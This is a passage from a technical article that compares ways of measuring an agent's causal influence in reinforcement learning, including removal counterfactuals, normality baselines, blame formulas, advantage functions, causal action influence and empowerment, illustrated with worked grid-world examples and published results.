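where |*Iₖ*| is the number of states in region *k* and |*bₖ*| is the number of objects on its list. This rewards short lists for large regions, and so for common situations. In a toy version with 12 states, a mover steps forward unless an obstacle is in the next cell. The best division lists the obstacle in exactly 2 states, the ones in which it blocks the mover.

Searching through all the divisions is impossible in larger environments. Their algorithm, JACI, instead trains two neural networks together. One takes the whole state as input and selects which objects to keep, and the other predicts the outcome from those objects alone. The training minimises the number of objects kept plus a weighted prediction error. The method hides an object from the predictor and checks whether the prediction gets worse, without removing the object from the imagined world.

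In a two-dimensional pushing task, JACI misidentified the causes of the block's movement in 13 per cent of cases. In a small version of the game *Breakout*, where the outcome was the ball's position, it did so in 3.6 per cent. The error rates were 41 and 35 per cent for a method that replaced each object's state with random values and checked whether the predicted outcome varied. That method is close to a but-for test, so its poor results fit the argument about distant obstacles, although an overall error rate doesn't separate false alarms from misses. Without careful tuning, JACI can classify everything as a cause, or nothing.

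### Taking an object away

A later paper with the same first author does imagine the object gone. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every object *i* has a null state, which represents its absence. Let *s* be the actual state and *s* ∘ *sᵢ* the same state with object *i* absent. Object *i* interacts with object *j* if

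*p*(*s*′*ⱼ* | *s*) ≠ *p*(*s*′*ⱼ* | *s* ∘ *sᵢ*)

In words, *i* interacts with *j* if removing *i* changes the probability of what actually happened to *j*. Two balls that collide interact, because either would have kept rolling straight without the other. A distant obstacle doesn't interact with a block that would have moved the same way without it. The test doesn't require a search over other positions for the obstacle, because absence is a single alternative, as the null action is for what the agent did.

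The test requires predicting what happens when objects are missing. In the basic procedure, a network trains on runs with different sets of objects, learning to predict each object's next state from whichever objects are present. The algorithm then compares the predictions with and without object *i*, and reports an interaction if including the object raises the log probability of the actual outcome by more than a threshold. A second network learns to reproduce these results, which is faster than repeating the test for every pair of objects. The first network tends to predict badly for combinations of objects it has never seen, and these errors look like interactions, so the two networks then train in turn.

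The next table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts in five environments, with the best result from three other methods in the last column. Interactions are rare in most of these environments, so Chuck and colleagues reweighted the test data to make interactions half of the cases. Guessing would therefore be wrong about 50 per cent of the time.

| Environment | Removal | JACI | Best of three others |
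|---|---|---|---|
| six colliding shapes | 7.4 | 30.6 | 16.0 |
| air hockey | 11.3 | 16.9 | 14.3 |
| robot arm pushing a block | 5.1 | 6.2 | 40.9 |
| robot in a kitchen | 7.2 | 19.7 | 21.8 |
| artificial system with six variables | 25.1 | 27.3 | 31.1 |

Removal did best in all five, though its lead over JACI in the artificial system is within the margin of error.

Chuck and colleagues used the verdicts to improve a training technique called hindsight relabelling. When a robot pushes a block to the wrong place, the algorithm treats that place as the goal, which turns the failed run into an example of success. This does harm if the robot never touched the block, because the run then teaches it to succeed by leaving the block alone. They therefore keep a run only if a chain of interactions leads from the robot's actions to the block. This reduced the experience needed for learning by a factor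 of up to four. The inferred interactions worked about as well as the true contacts from the simulator, and sometimes better. The saving is in experience rather than computing time. For the same number of training steps, the version with inferred interactions took between 1.4 and 2.7 times as many hours as ordinary relabelling.

### Where removal has no clear meaning

In the four physical environments in the table, no object was ever missing from the training data, so Chuck and colleagues used a shortcut they call simulated nulling. If an object moves as predicted from its own state, for example by keeping a constant speed, they assume nothing is acting on it. They then hide some of the other objects at random and treat the result as data from a world without those objects.

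This is reasonable for balls and pucks, but it would fail for steady support. It is easy to predict from the box alone that a box on a table will stay where it is, so the shortcut would imply that removing the table changes nothing. By the definition, the table does interact with the box, because the box would fall without it. The error rates don't show how often this matters. In the physical environments, the correct answers came from a record of which objects were touching, so the rates measure agreement with contact, which can differ from what removing an object would show. Chuck and colleagues suggest that their method may sometimes reject contacts that barely move the target.

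Removal also misses causes that back each other up. If two robot arms push a box and either could have moved it alone, removing one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. The strict but-for test had the same problem with two buttons that both push the box. An appendix to the paper gives a fuller definition, based on the smallest set of objects whose joint removal would have changed the outcome. That set would be the two arms together, but the algorithm removes only one object at a time.

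Some parts of a state have no absent version. It is easy to imagine a room without a chair, but much harder to imagine one without a temperature. Even for ordinary objects, keeping everything else the same does not always determine the outcome. If we remove a closed door, we have to decide whether to leave a hole or a wall. If we remove a recommender system, its users will spend the time on something else, perhaps another recommender.

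In the box state, removing the agent gives the same result as using the null action. Without the agent, the box would have stayed where it was, so the agent gets credit for the box if it goes left but not if it stays. Removing the agent also reveals an influence that doesn't show up with the null action. Suppose another character pushes a box into an agent that is standing still, and the box stops. With "stay" as the null action, the agent has no effect on the box, but compared with a world without the agent, it has stopped the box by being in the way. In the bomb state, this comparison can't be made, because removing the agent also removes its health and leaves no number to compare the loss with.

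Actions are harder still to remove, because an agent that is present always takes one, even if it is "stay". To find out which object an agent controls directly, Chuck and colleagues train one set of models that receive the action and another that don't, and look for the object whose prediction improves most when the model receives the action. A model trained without the action learns an average over whatever the agent did in the training data, so the comparison is with the agent's usual behaviour rather than with doing nothing.

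## The usual, average or best available outcome as the comparison

A measure can use the usual outcome as its baseline instead of inaction or absence. The idea comes from research on how people judge causes. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, propose that when we ask whether something caused an outcome, we compare what happened only with alternatives that are at least as normal.

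### Lightning and oxygen

Suppose a forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen. Let *L*, *O* and *F* be 1 if there is lightning, oxygen and fire, and 0 if not. Then *F* = min(*L*, *O*), and both the lightning and the oxygen pass the but-for test. To show that the fire depended on the lightning, we can point to a possible world with oxygen but no lightning, and so no fire, which is an ordinary day in the forest. To show that it depended on the oxygen, we have to imagine lightning striking a forest that has no air. Halpern and Hitchcock call such a world a witness, and they rank worlds by how normal they are:

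(*L* = 0, *O* = 1, *F* = 0) ⪰ (*L* = 1, *O* = 1, *F* = 1) ≻ (*L* = 1, *O* = 0, *F* = 0)

Here ⪰ means "at least as normal as" and ≻ means "more normal than". The world in the middle is the actual one. A cause needs a witness that is at least as normal as the actual world, so the lightning qualifies as a cause but the oxygen doesn't. If several causes qualify, the best is the one with the most normal witness.

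Halpern and Hitchcock work through the example with a lit match instead of lightning. They add that in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the ranking would change, and we would be willing to call the oxygen a cause of the fire.

The ranking determines which counterfactuals count, but it doesn't change what would have happened without the oxygen. Lewis left the choice of counterfactuals to speakers, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock include it in the definition, where a program can use it.

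Halpern (2008) had already proposed a version of the condition in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*. He based it on an observation by the psychologists Kahneman and Miller that when people imagine how an event might not have happened, they tend to change something exceptional rather than routine about the events that led to it.

### Same equations, different verdicts

Halpern and Hitchcock want normality in the definition because two situations can have identical equations and still warrant different verdicts about causes. If lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire, it seems reasonable to call both causes. If an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee, but a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, the man survives. His survival requires either no poison or some antidote, just as the fire requires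 either lightning or a match, yet most people would say the antidote didn't cause his survival.

The witness for the antidote is a world with poison and no antidote. This world is less normal than the actual world in one respect, because people don't typically poison coffee, and more normal in another, because they don't typically add antidotes. Halpern and Hitchcock treat the two worlds as incomparable. The antidote has no witness that is at least as normal as the actual world, so it isn't a cause.

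The box and bomb states pose the same problem, but ranking worlds by how normal they are can distinguish them. If agents don't normally push boxes for no reason, the world in which the agent goes left is less normal than the one in which it stays, so staying is not a cause of the box being at rest. If agents normally step away from bombs, the world in which the agent moves right is at least as normal as the actual one, so staying is a cause of the loss. The table of effects doesn't include what agents normally do, so someone has to supply the ranking.

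Whoever supplies it has a lot of freedom. For the plant that nobody watered, Halpern and Hitchcock reproduce four philosophical positions by changing only the ranking:

- If watering is always less normal than not watering, the neighbour's omission is not a cause, as Beebee held.
- If a world in which the neighbour waters the plant is as normal as one with cooler weather, the omission is as good a cause as the heat, and so is every stranger's omission. This is close to Lewis's view.
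- If the watered plant ranks below cooler weather but not below what actually happened, the omission is a cause of a lesser kind, as some other philosophers believe.
- If the promise makes watering normal for this neighbour but not for strangers, the result is McGrath's.

In *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), the same two authors concede that a modeller can make any causal claim false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every possible witness. They reply that people can argue rationally about such rankings. For example, a lawyer who claims that a defendant caused some harm must give reasons for the norms she relies on.

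### Professor Smith's pen

Psychologists have found that normality affects causal judgments, though not always in the way a simple baseline would predict. Knobe and Fraser told people about a philosophy department where administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to take an important message. Halpern and Hitchcock report that, on a scale from −3 to +3, people's average agreement was 2.2 that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 that the assistant did.

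Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and got average ratings of 4.05 for the professor, which is about neutral, and 2.51 for the assistant. The gap was about 1.5 points, down from 3.4 on the original seven-point scale, but still statistically significant. When the story allowed professors to take pens too, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53. The assistant did the same thing in both stories, so people seem to compare the candidate causes rather than judge each one separately.

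"Normal" can mean what happens most often or what a rule requires. In the original story both groups usually take pens, so frequency can't explain why people blamed the professor more. The department's rule probably explains it. This makes normality hard to compute, because a program can count how often something happens but can't find a rule that way.

The effect also depends on how the causes combine. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), growing evidence indicates that people name the abnormal cause when every cause was necessary, as with the pens, but the normal cause when any one would have been enough. The paper suggests, as a partial explanation, that speakers pick the cause that would be most useful to a listener who wants to change the outcome. A measure that always gives less credit to the more usual action can match only the first of these patterns.

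### Three baselines

Corcoll and Vicente cite Halpern and Hitchcock for the idea of comparing what happened with what would normally happen, and they turn it into a subtraction. This is already a different proposal, since Halpern and Hitchcock rank whole worlds and subtract nothing. Corcoll and Vicente take the normal outcome to be the most common one across the available actions:

credit(*a*) = *e*(*a*) − mode { *e*(*b*) : *b* ∈ *A* }

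where the mode is the value that occurs most often. Their agent estimates each *e*(*b*) with a neural network and rounds the estimates to whole numbers before counting them, because two unrounded estimates would hardly ever be equal. The rounding does no harm in a grid world, where things move by whole cells. In a world with continuous movement, it would decide which outcomes count as the same.

Corcoll and colleagues replaced the most common outcome with the average:

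credit(*a*) = *e*(*a*) − Σ*ᵦ* π(*b*) *e*(*b*)

where the sum runs over all the actions *b*, and π(*b*) is the weight of action *b*, such as the probability that the agent's policy picks it.

The third baseline is the best alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define how far an agent deserves blame for an outcome φ, such as losing health. They start with how much more likely the action *a* makes φ than an alternative *b* would:

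δ(*a*, *b*) = max(0, P(φ | *do*(*a*)) − P(φ | *do*(*b*)))

Then they discount this for the cost of the alternative and take the largest result:

blame(*a*) = max*ᵦ* [ δ(*a*, *b*) × (*N* − max(0, *c*(*b*) − *c*(*a*))) / *N* ]

where *c* is the cost of an action and *N* is a number greater than any of the costs. The larger *N* is, the less the costs matter.

They need the discount for cases like this one. Bob could have saved Tom's life by giving up his own, but he did nothing and Tom died. Here δ is 1, the largest possible value, yet we don't usually blame Bob. If we set the cost of Bob's life at 95 and *N* at 100, his degree of blame is only 0.05. If Bob could also have called for help at no cost, with a 50% chance of saving Tom, his blame rises to 0.5, because the formula discounts each alternative before it takes the largest result.

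An agent has a separate degree of blame for each outcome. In another of their examples, six people will die if the agent doesn't pull a lever. Pulling it gives one of them an 80 per cent chance of survival but can't save the other five. An agent that doesn't pull the lever has a degree of blame of 0.8 for that one person's death, before any adjustment for the cost of pulling it, and 0 for each of the other five deaths.

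The probabilities can differ from the agent's own. A doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings may believe it is safe, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge him by the probabilities he should have had.

### The box and the bomb under each baseline

The table applies the three baselines to the two states. A push to the left counts as −1, the average gives all five actions equal weight, and the last column excludes costs.

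| Action | Box: most common | Box: average | Health: most common | Health: average | Blame for lost health: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | −1 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 |
| right | 0 | +0.2 | +1 | +0.8 | 0 |
| up | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 |
| down | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 |
| stay | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 |

Using the most common outcome as the baseline gives the same numbers as using the null action "stay", but the designer no longer has to name a null action. Staying next to the bomb still gets 0. Corcoll and Vicente objected to the null action with the example of an approaching enemy. Their objection also applies to their own baseline unless most of the available actions would have avoided the enemy. If only one would have, as in the bomb state, an agent that stands still gets 0.

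For the agent's own position, the most common change depends on how we count changes. If we count the horizontal and vertical changes separately, 0 is the most common value of each, so staying gets no credit. If we treat each change of position as a single item, all five are different, so none is the most common.

With the average baseline, every action that leaves the box alone gets +0.2, as if it had pushed the box a fifth of a cell to the right. Staying next to the bomb gets −0.2, which is hard to reconcile with Corcoll and colleagues' conclusion that the agent controlled the loss. That score is a quarter the size of what the agent gets for moving right. It is also no larger than the score for standing beside the box, so if 0.2 is enough to count as control, the agent also controls the resting box.

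Their equation would support their verdict if the average were taken over a policy that usually avoids bombs. If an agent moves right 90 per cent of the time, its average change in health is −0.1, so staying scores −0.9.

The agent gets full blame for staying only under the best-alternative baseline. The table has no such column for the box, because a box at rest isn't a bad outcome. If we applied the formula anyway, staying would get the full score of 1, since going left would have moved the box.

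Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner run into the same problem with praise. Suppose Bob does nothing and Tom lives. Bob could have shot Tom, so comparing his inaction with every alternative would give him the highest possible score for Tom's survival. They therefore measure praise against a single default action, typically doing nothing, and give it only for outcomes the agent intended. The blame formula distinguishes the lost health from the resting box only because someone has already decided which outcomes are bad.

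It also works poorly when several agents cause the same harm. If many fishermen overfish and the stocks collapse, each may reasonably have believed that the others would overfish whatever he did. Each then has a degree of blame close to 0, although the group could have prevented the collapse and has a degree of blame close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave how to divide the group's blame for later research.

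### The advantage function

Reinforcement learning had a comparison with the average long before anyone applied it to boxes. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards. *V*(*s*) is the total reward it can expect if it follows its policy from the start, which is the average of *Q* over the actions that the policy might pick. The difference is the advantage of the action:

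advantage(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Σ*ᵦ* π(*b*) *Q*(*s*, *b*)

Many algorithms use the advantage to decide which actions to make more likely. Corcoll and Vicente point out that it estimates the causal effect of an action on the total reward, with the policy's average as the normal outcome. It has the same form as the average baseline, but uses the total reward in place of the effect. If the reward in the bomb state were the change in health, and the game ended after that step, the advantages would be +0.8 for moving right and −0.2 for every other action, as in the table.

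The advantage of an action depends on how good the agent is. If a policy always picks the best action, *V*(*s*) equals the largest *Q*(*s*, *b*), so no action has a positive advantage. In the bomb state, staying has an advantage of −0.2 for an agent that acts at random, −0.9 for one that moves right 90 per cent of the time, and −1 for one that always moves right. As the agent improves, the average baseline turns into the best-alternative baseline without the discount for cost.

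But rewards can be better or worse, so a negative advantage means that the action was worse than usual. A negative credit for the box means only that the box went further left than usual.

### Why the average needs a threshold

For effects with only two possible values, the average baseline is no more selective than the "some alternative" test, which credits either every action or none.

Call the values *u* and *v*, and suppose that every action has some weight in the average. Let *p* be the total weight of the actions that lead to *u*. The average effect is *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*. Subtracting it gives

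credit for an action that leads to *u* = (1 − *p*)(*u* − *v*)

credit for an action that leads to *v* = −*p*(*u* − *v*)

If both values can occur, *p* is strictly between 0 and 1, so every action gets nonzero credit. If every action leads to the same value, they all get zero. The average baseline therefore credits exactly the same actions as the "some alternative" test and changes only how much credit each one gets.

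When an outcome can take three values, an action can score 0 just because its result happens to equal the average. Suppose three equally likely actions push a box by 0, 1 and 2 cells. The average is 1, so an agent that pushes the box 1 cell scores 0, and one that leaves it alone scores −1.

In the two-valued case, the designer therefore has to add a threshold to exclude anything. Corcoll and colleagues do this when they turn the output of a network trained on the average baseline into a map of what the agent controlled. With any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8, the agent in the box state gets credit for the push but not for standing still, and in the bomb state it gets credit for moving away but not for staying. This happens because the rarer outcome gets the larger credit. If both outcomes are equally common, their credits are the same size and no threshold can separate them.

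Rearranging the formula shows why rarity matters:

*e*(*a*) − Σ*ᵦ* π(*b*) *e*(*b*) = (1 − π(*a*)) × (average of *e*(*a*) − *e*(*b*) over the other actions *b*)

The credit is the difference the action makes compared with the other available actions, multiplied by the probability that the agent would have done something else. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015), a response to Halpern and Hitchcock, similarly multiplies how likely the effect is to disappear if we remove the cause by how likely the cause was to be absent in the first place. Removing the oxygen would certainly have prevented the fire, but oxygen is almost never absent, so it gets almost no credit.

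### Longer action lists and settled habits

The average and the most common outcome both depend on how many actions lead to each outcome, so they change when the list of actions does. Suppose a programmer adds five buttons that do the same as "left". Six of the ten actions now push the box, so a moving box is the most common outcome. With that baseline, pushing gets 0 and staying gets +1, as if the agent had stopped the box from moving. With the average baseline, pushing gets −0.4 and staying gets +0.6. The null action and best alternative baselines give the same results as before, because the extra buttons add no new outcome.

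Real action lists contain such repetitions. The Atari joystick allows 18 combinations of direction and fire button. Six of these include "left", and in many games some of the 18 combinations have the same effect.

With continuous actions, even "equal weight" is ambiguous. Suppose a robot can push a box at any speed from 0 to 2 metres per second. If every speed is equally likely, the average speed is 1 metre per second. If every level of energy is equally likely instead, the average speed is about 1.33, because energy grows with the square of speed. Whether a push at 1.2 metres per second is faster than average therefore depends on whether the robot's actions are described by speed or by energy.

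Weighting the actions by the agent's policy avoids the problem with duplicate buttons, provided that the duplicates don't change how often the agent pushes. But the credit for an action then depends on how often the agent takes it. If the agent pushes the box 90 per cent of the time, the average effect is −0.9, so the credit has a magnitude of only 0.1 for pushing and 0.9 for staying.

Comparing an outcome with the usual one can be reasonable. If a machine on a production line pushes boxes all day and one day stops, we want to know why it stopped. The comparison is much less reasonable when the habit is bad. Suppose an agent stays next to bombs 90 per cent of the time and divides the remaining 10 per cent equally among the other four actions. Its average change in health is −0.975, so staying is credited with only −0.025, and the agent is almost entirely excused because it is habitually reckless.

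Jonathan Livengood put a similar case to Halpern and Hitchcock. If everyone knows that the neighbour who promised to water the plant is unreliable, nobody expects her to do it, so she could perhaps escape responsibility by deliberately building a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that she would be just as morally blameworthy, but that people might see her as less of a cause and assign some of the responsibility to the owner who relied on her.

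One could compare the agent with other agents instead of with its own past. Halpern and Hitchcock mention that psychologists have not settled which comparison people make, since behaviour can be typical of a person or of that person's group. For the reckless agent, comparing it with others would give a more sensible answer if the others usually avoid bombs, but it requires data on what they do.

Corcoll and colleagues list their reliance on the policy as a limitation, and they acknowledge that what counts as normal depends on the context and should be learned. But it is difficult to decide what to learn it from. A program that counted who took pens from the receptionist's desk would find that professors take them as often as anyone else, so it would have no reason to single out Professor Smith.

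## Mutual information between actions and outcomes

Subtracting an average effect only works for outcomes that are numbers, such as positions or health. A measure built on probabilities also works for outcomes that aren't numbers. It compares how well an observer could predict the outcome with and without knowing the agent's action.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If outcome *y* has probability *p*(*y*), the entropy in bits is

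*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of ten equally likely outcomes, which have an entropy of about 3.32 bits.

The mutual information between two quantities is the amount by which learning one of them reduces the entropy of the other, on average:

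*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*)

Here *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the entropy of *Y* that remains once *Z* is known. The mutual information is 0 if knowing *Z* doesn't help predict *Y*, and it equals *H*(*Y*) if knowing *Z* is enough to predict *Y* with certainty. It is also symmetric, so *Y* provides as much information about *Z* as *Z* does about *Y*. A measure of influence therefore needs further conditions, because the formula can't show which of the two influences the other, or whether a third variable influences both.

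### Causal action influence

Seitzer and colleagues supply these conditions in causal action influence (CAI). For object *j* in state *s*, they define it as

*Cⱼ*(*s*) = *I*(*S*′*ⱼ*; *A* | *S* = *s*)

where *A* is the action and *S*′*ⱼ* is the object's next state. The calculation holds the current state fixed and assumes that the agent picks its action uniformly at random.

Fixing the state matters because agents usually choose their actions in response to what they see. Belikov describes an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Across the two rooms, its action reveals a lot about where it is, even though turning left didn't put it there.

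Picking actions at random is an intervention, so the actions can't be correlated with anything the state description leaves out. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a mathematical account of agency, warns that mistaking outside structure for the agent's choice can inflate a measure of this kind. Seitzer and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the whole state, which rules out hidden factors.

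They can choose actions uniformly because they proved that every policy that tries every action gives the same yes-or-no answer about whether an object's next state depends on the action. The next state depends on the action only if at least two actions give it different probabilities, and a policy that tries every action will sometimes try those two. If all actions give it the same probabilities, the answer is no under every policy.

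But the number of bits does depend on the policy. In the box state, it depends on how often the agent goes left:

| Probability of going left | Mutual information with the box (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 20% (uniform) | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

The mutual information under each of the first four policies shows that the agent can influence the box, though the amounts differ by a factor of more than ten. The proof doesn't apply to the last policy, because an agent following it never tries the other actions.

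### What staying still gets

CAI is an average over actions, which makes it possible to see what each one contributes:

*Cⱼ*(*s*) = average over *a* of *D*(*a*), where *D*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*′*ⱼ* | *s*, *a*) log₂ [ *p*(*s*′*ⱼ* | *s*, *a*) / *p*(*s*′*ⱼ* | *s*) ]

The sum runs over the object's possible next states. *D*(*a*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities after action *a* are from those for an agent that acts at random. This resembles the average baseline, but it compares whole distributions rather than subtracting an average effect.

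If each action has only one possible outcome, *D*(*a*) is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the share of actions with the same outcome as *a*. In the box state, "left" is the only one of the five actions that moves the box, so it gets log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The other four leave the box in place, so each gets log₂(5/4) = 0.32 bits. The average is (2.32 + 4 × 0.32) / 5 = 0.72 bits.

An agent that stays still therefore gets 0.32 bits for a box that doesn't move. In the bomb state, moving right gets 2.32 bits and staying gets 0.32, so the agent gets the same credit for the lost health as for the resting box. *D*(*a*) is never negative, and if outcomes are deterministic, it is zero only when every action has the same outcome. Splitting CAI into its terms therefore credits either every action or none, as the "some alternative" test does, but in different amounts.

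Seitzer and colleagues use CAI only to judge whether the situation puts the agent "in control" of an object. An average over all the actions suits that purpose because the result doesn't depend on which action the agent takes.

They do use the separate terms to choose actions for exploration, picking the action with the largest *D*(*a*). In the box state, that action is the push. But like the average baseline, the rule selects for the rarest outcome. With the five duplicate "left" buttons added, the six actions that push the box get 0.74 bits each and the four that leave it alone get 1.32, so the rule picks one of those four.

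Pointwise mutual information is a finer measure: the logarithm inside *D*(*a*), evaluated for the outcome that occurred. Belikov notes that it can be negative, although its average can't. Suppose a push fails one time in ten, so that a randomly acting agent leaves the box in place 82 per cent of the time. A successful push gets log₂(0.9/0.18) = 2.32 bits, and a failed one gets log₂(0.1/0.82) = −3.04 bits, because pushing made the box unlikely to stay in place. The measure sensibly distinguishes successful pushes from failed ones, but it also gives staying still log₂(1/0.82) = 0.29 bits.

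Mutual information also doesn't measure the size of an effect. In a deterministic environment, pushing the box ten cells gives the same number of bits as pushing it one. With noise, a larger push gives more bits because it is easier to tell apart from random movement, but only until an observer can tell the two apart perfectly.

### Empowerment measures potential

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a related measure, empowerment, in 2005. They treated the agent's actions as signals that it sends through the environment, and asked how many bits could get through. Their definition covers a sequence of *n* actions and the observation that follows the last one. For a single step, it is

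*E*(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *S* = *s*)

where *p*(*a*) is any rule for choosing actions at random. Applied to the box alone, the maximum is 1 bit, which the agent reaches by going left half the time. The duplicate buttons make no difference, because the agent can still push half the time, whereas they raise CAI from 0.72 to 0.97 bits. CAI can never exceed one-step empowerment over the same object, since uniform choice is one of the rules in the maximum.

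Empowerment usually concerns the whole state, as Seitzer and colleagues point out, and this can hide the agent's influence on the box. The agent in the box state can reach five cells, so its empowerment over the whole state is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the same as in an empty room. The box adds nothing because if the agent has moved left, the box must have moved too.

The maximum explains why empowerment can't show what an agent did. The calculation uses the best rule for choosing actions, whether or not the agent follows it. An agent that never touches the box still has 1 bit of empowerment over it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) quotes Capdepuy's 2011 work on the subject: "The actual controller of the agent is not considered." The paper also gives the example of a car with a full tank, which can reach more places than a car with an empty one, even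 if it stays in the garage.

Later work keeps this feature when measuring the options of a person whom a robot is helping. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) takes the maximum over every way the person could respond to events, but treats the result only as a score for the state. The formula doesn't include the person's actual behaviour, which depends on their goals.

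An obvious fix is to drop the maximum and use the agent's own behaviour. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, which keeps the maximum, from effective empowerment, which depends on what the agent does. A mountain peak has high potential empowerment because a hiker there can choose from many trails. The hiker's effective empowerment comes from walking down different trails on different occasions. To calculate effective empowerment, the paper gives the agent a set of skills, each a way of behaving, and measures how much information the choice of skill gives about where the agent ends up. Potential empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all sets of skills.

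Effective empowerment does depend on behaviour, but it can give an agent too little credit. An agent that pushes the box at every opportunity has 0 bits of influence over it, as in the last row of the table, because knowing that it pushed provides no new information. The average baseline also gave too little credit for settled habits.

Abel and colleagues' results extend this to all agents that act without randomness. They define an agent's plasticity as the influence of its observations on its actions, and prove that it always equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. In an environment without randomness, every agent has zero plasticity, because nothing the agent observes could have been different. Swapping the agent and the environment in the proof implies that an agent whose observations fully determine its actions has zero empowerment. A robot with a fixed program could rearrange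 a kitchen and still have zero empowerment. Taking the maximum over a set of possible agents avoids this, but again credits the robot with things it never did.

In any version of the measure, more bits need not mean more useful control. Ji and colleagues prove that in environments with a finite number of states, high potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to new tasks, if no kind of task is favoured over another. The guarantee fails when states are continuous, because an agent can then have arbitrarily many bits and still gain almost nothing in reward. This can happen, for instance, if the agent can set a dial to a million positions that all do nearly the same thing.

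### Subtracting the noise

Measuring how varied an object's next state is would be a simpler way to look for influence, but it would also give the agent credit for noise, as with the spider in the box state. The measure has some basis, since a lot could happen in many of the states where an agent has options. The table assumes that actions are chosen uniformly at random.

| Object | Entropy of its next state | Entropy left for someone who knows the action | Mutual information |
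|---|---|---|---|
| agent's position | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 |
| box | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| spider | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

Knowing the agent's action doesn't help to predict the spider, so all 2 bits of the spider's entropy remain, and subtracting them leaves zero. Entropy alone would make the agent seem to have nearly three times as much influence over the spider as over the box. Mutual information also doesn't require deciding whether the spider would have taken the same step if the agent had acted differently, because the calculation compares the spider's probabilities after each action, which are always the same.

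The subtraction also accounts for partial control. Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the light changes at random whatever the mouse does. In the room at the other end, the mouse controls the light, and in the rooms between, the lever works some of the time. As a simplified version, suppose the lever has two positions, which the mouse uses equally often, and the light follows the lever with probability *q* and is otherwise random. The light's entropy is 1 bit in every room, while the mutual information is 0 bits for *q* = 0, 0.19 for *q* = 0.5, and 1 for *q* = 1. A lever that works half the time carries less than a fifth of the information of a reliable one, so mutual information isn't proportional to how often the lever works.

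### How well CAI detects possible influence

In 2021, Seitzer and colleagues tested whether CAI could identify the states in which an agent can affect an object. They trained a neural network to predict the object's next position for any action, and its uncertainty about that position. In each state, they sampled 64 random actions and averaged the divergence of each action's prediction from the mixture of all 64 predictions.

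They used two simulated environments. In 1DSlide, an agent on a line must hit an object so that it slides to a target. To find the correct answers, they simulated full acceleration in both directions and checked whether the object's state changed. In FetchPickAndPlace, a robot arm with a gripper lifts an object from a table. Here they approximated the correct answers by working out how far the gripper could move in one step. They counted the robot as in control if the object was within that range or if the gripper touched it in the next step.

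The table gives the average precision of four methods. The states are ranked by each method's score, from highest to lowest. For each state where the agent has control, precision is the share of states ranked at or above it where the agent has control, and average precision is the mean of these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of all states where the agent has control, which was 0.45 in the FetchPickAndPlace test.

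| Method | 1DSlide | FetchPickAndPlace |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| contact sensing | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| entropy | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| attention weights | 0.13 | 0.44 |

Attention weights, which are numbers inside one type of neural network that show how strongly each input feeds into a prediction, did no better than guessing here.

CAI outperforms contact sensing on a test whose correct answers record what the robot could do. If the gripper hovers just above the object and moves away, the robot counts as in control. CAI should give that state a high score, while a contact sensor registers nothing and is marked wrong. However, the sensor's reading is more useful for determining whether the robot moved the object. The test therefore shows that CAI finds objects the robot could control, but not how well it would identify the ones the robot did control.

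The entropy result is also weaker evidence than it looks. The main text describes this method as measuring the entropy of the object's next state, but the formula in the appendix averages the entropies of the predictions for each action. This average is the entropy that remains once the action is known, which is the part CAI subtracts. In simulators with so little randomness, it probably reflects the network's prediction uncertainty, which would tend to be highest near contact. Total entropy might well have scored close to CAI, because there was little noise to remove. The support for the subtraction therefore comes from examples like the spider rather than from this comparison.

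CAI's accuracy fell gradually as Seitzer and colleagues added noise to the observations. It was also lower on data from a robot acting at random, though they still considered the performance quite good. That robot could influence the object in only 3.3 per cent of states, a share closer to what an untrained robot would meet. In one episode, CAI missed several steps in which the gripper hovered near the object, though the labels were approximate and may sometimes have been wrong.

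### Newer uses and a local alternative

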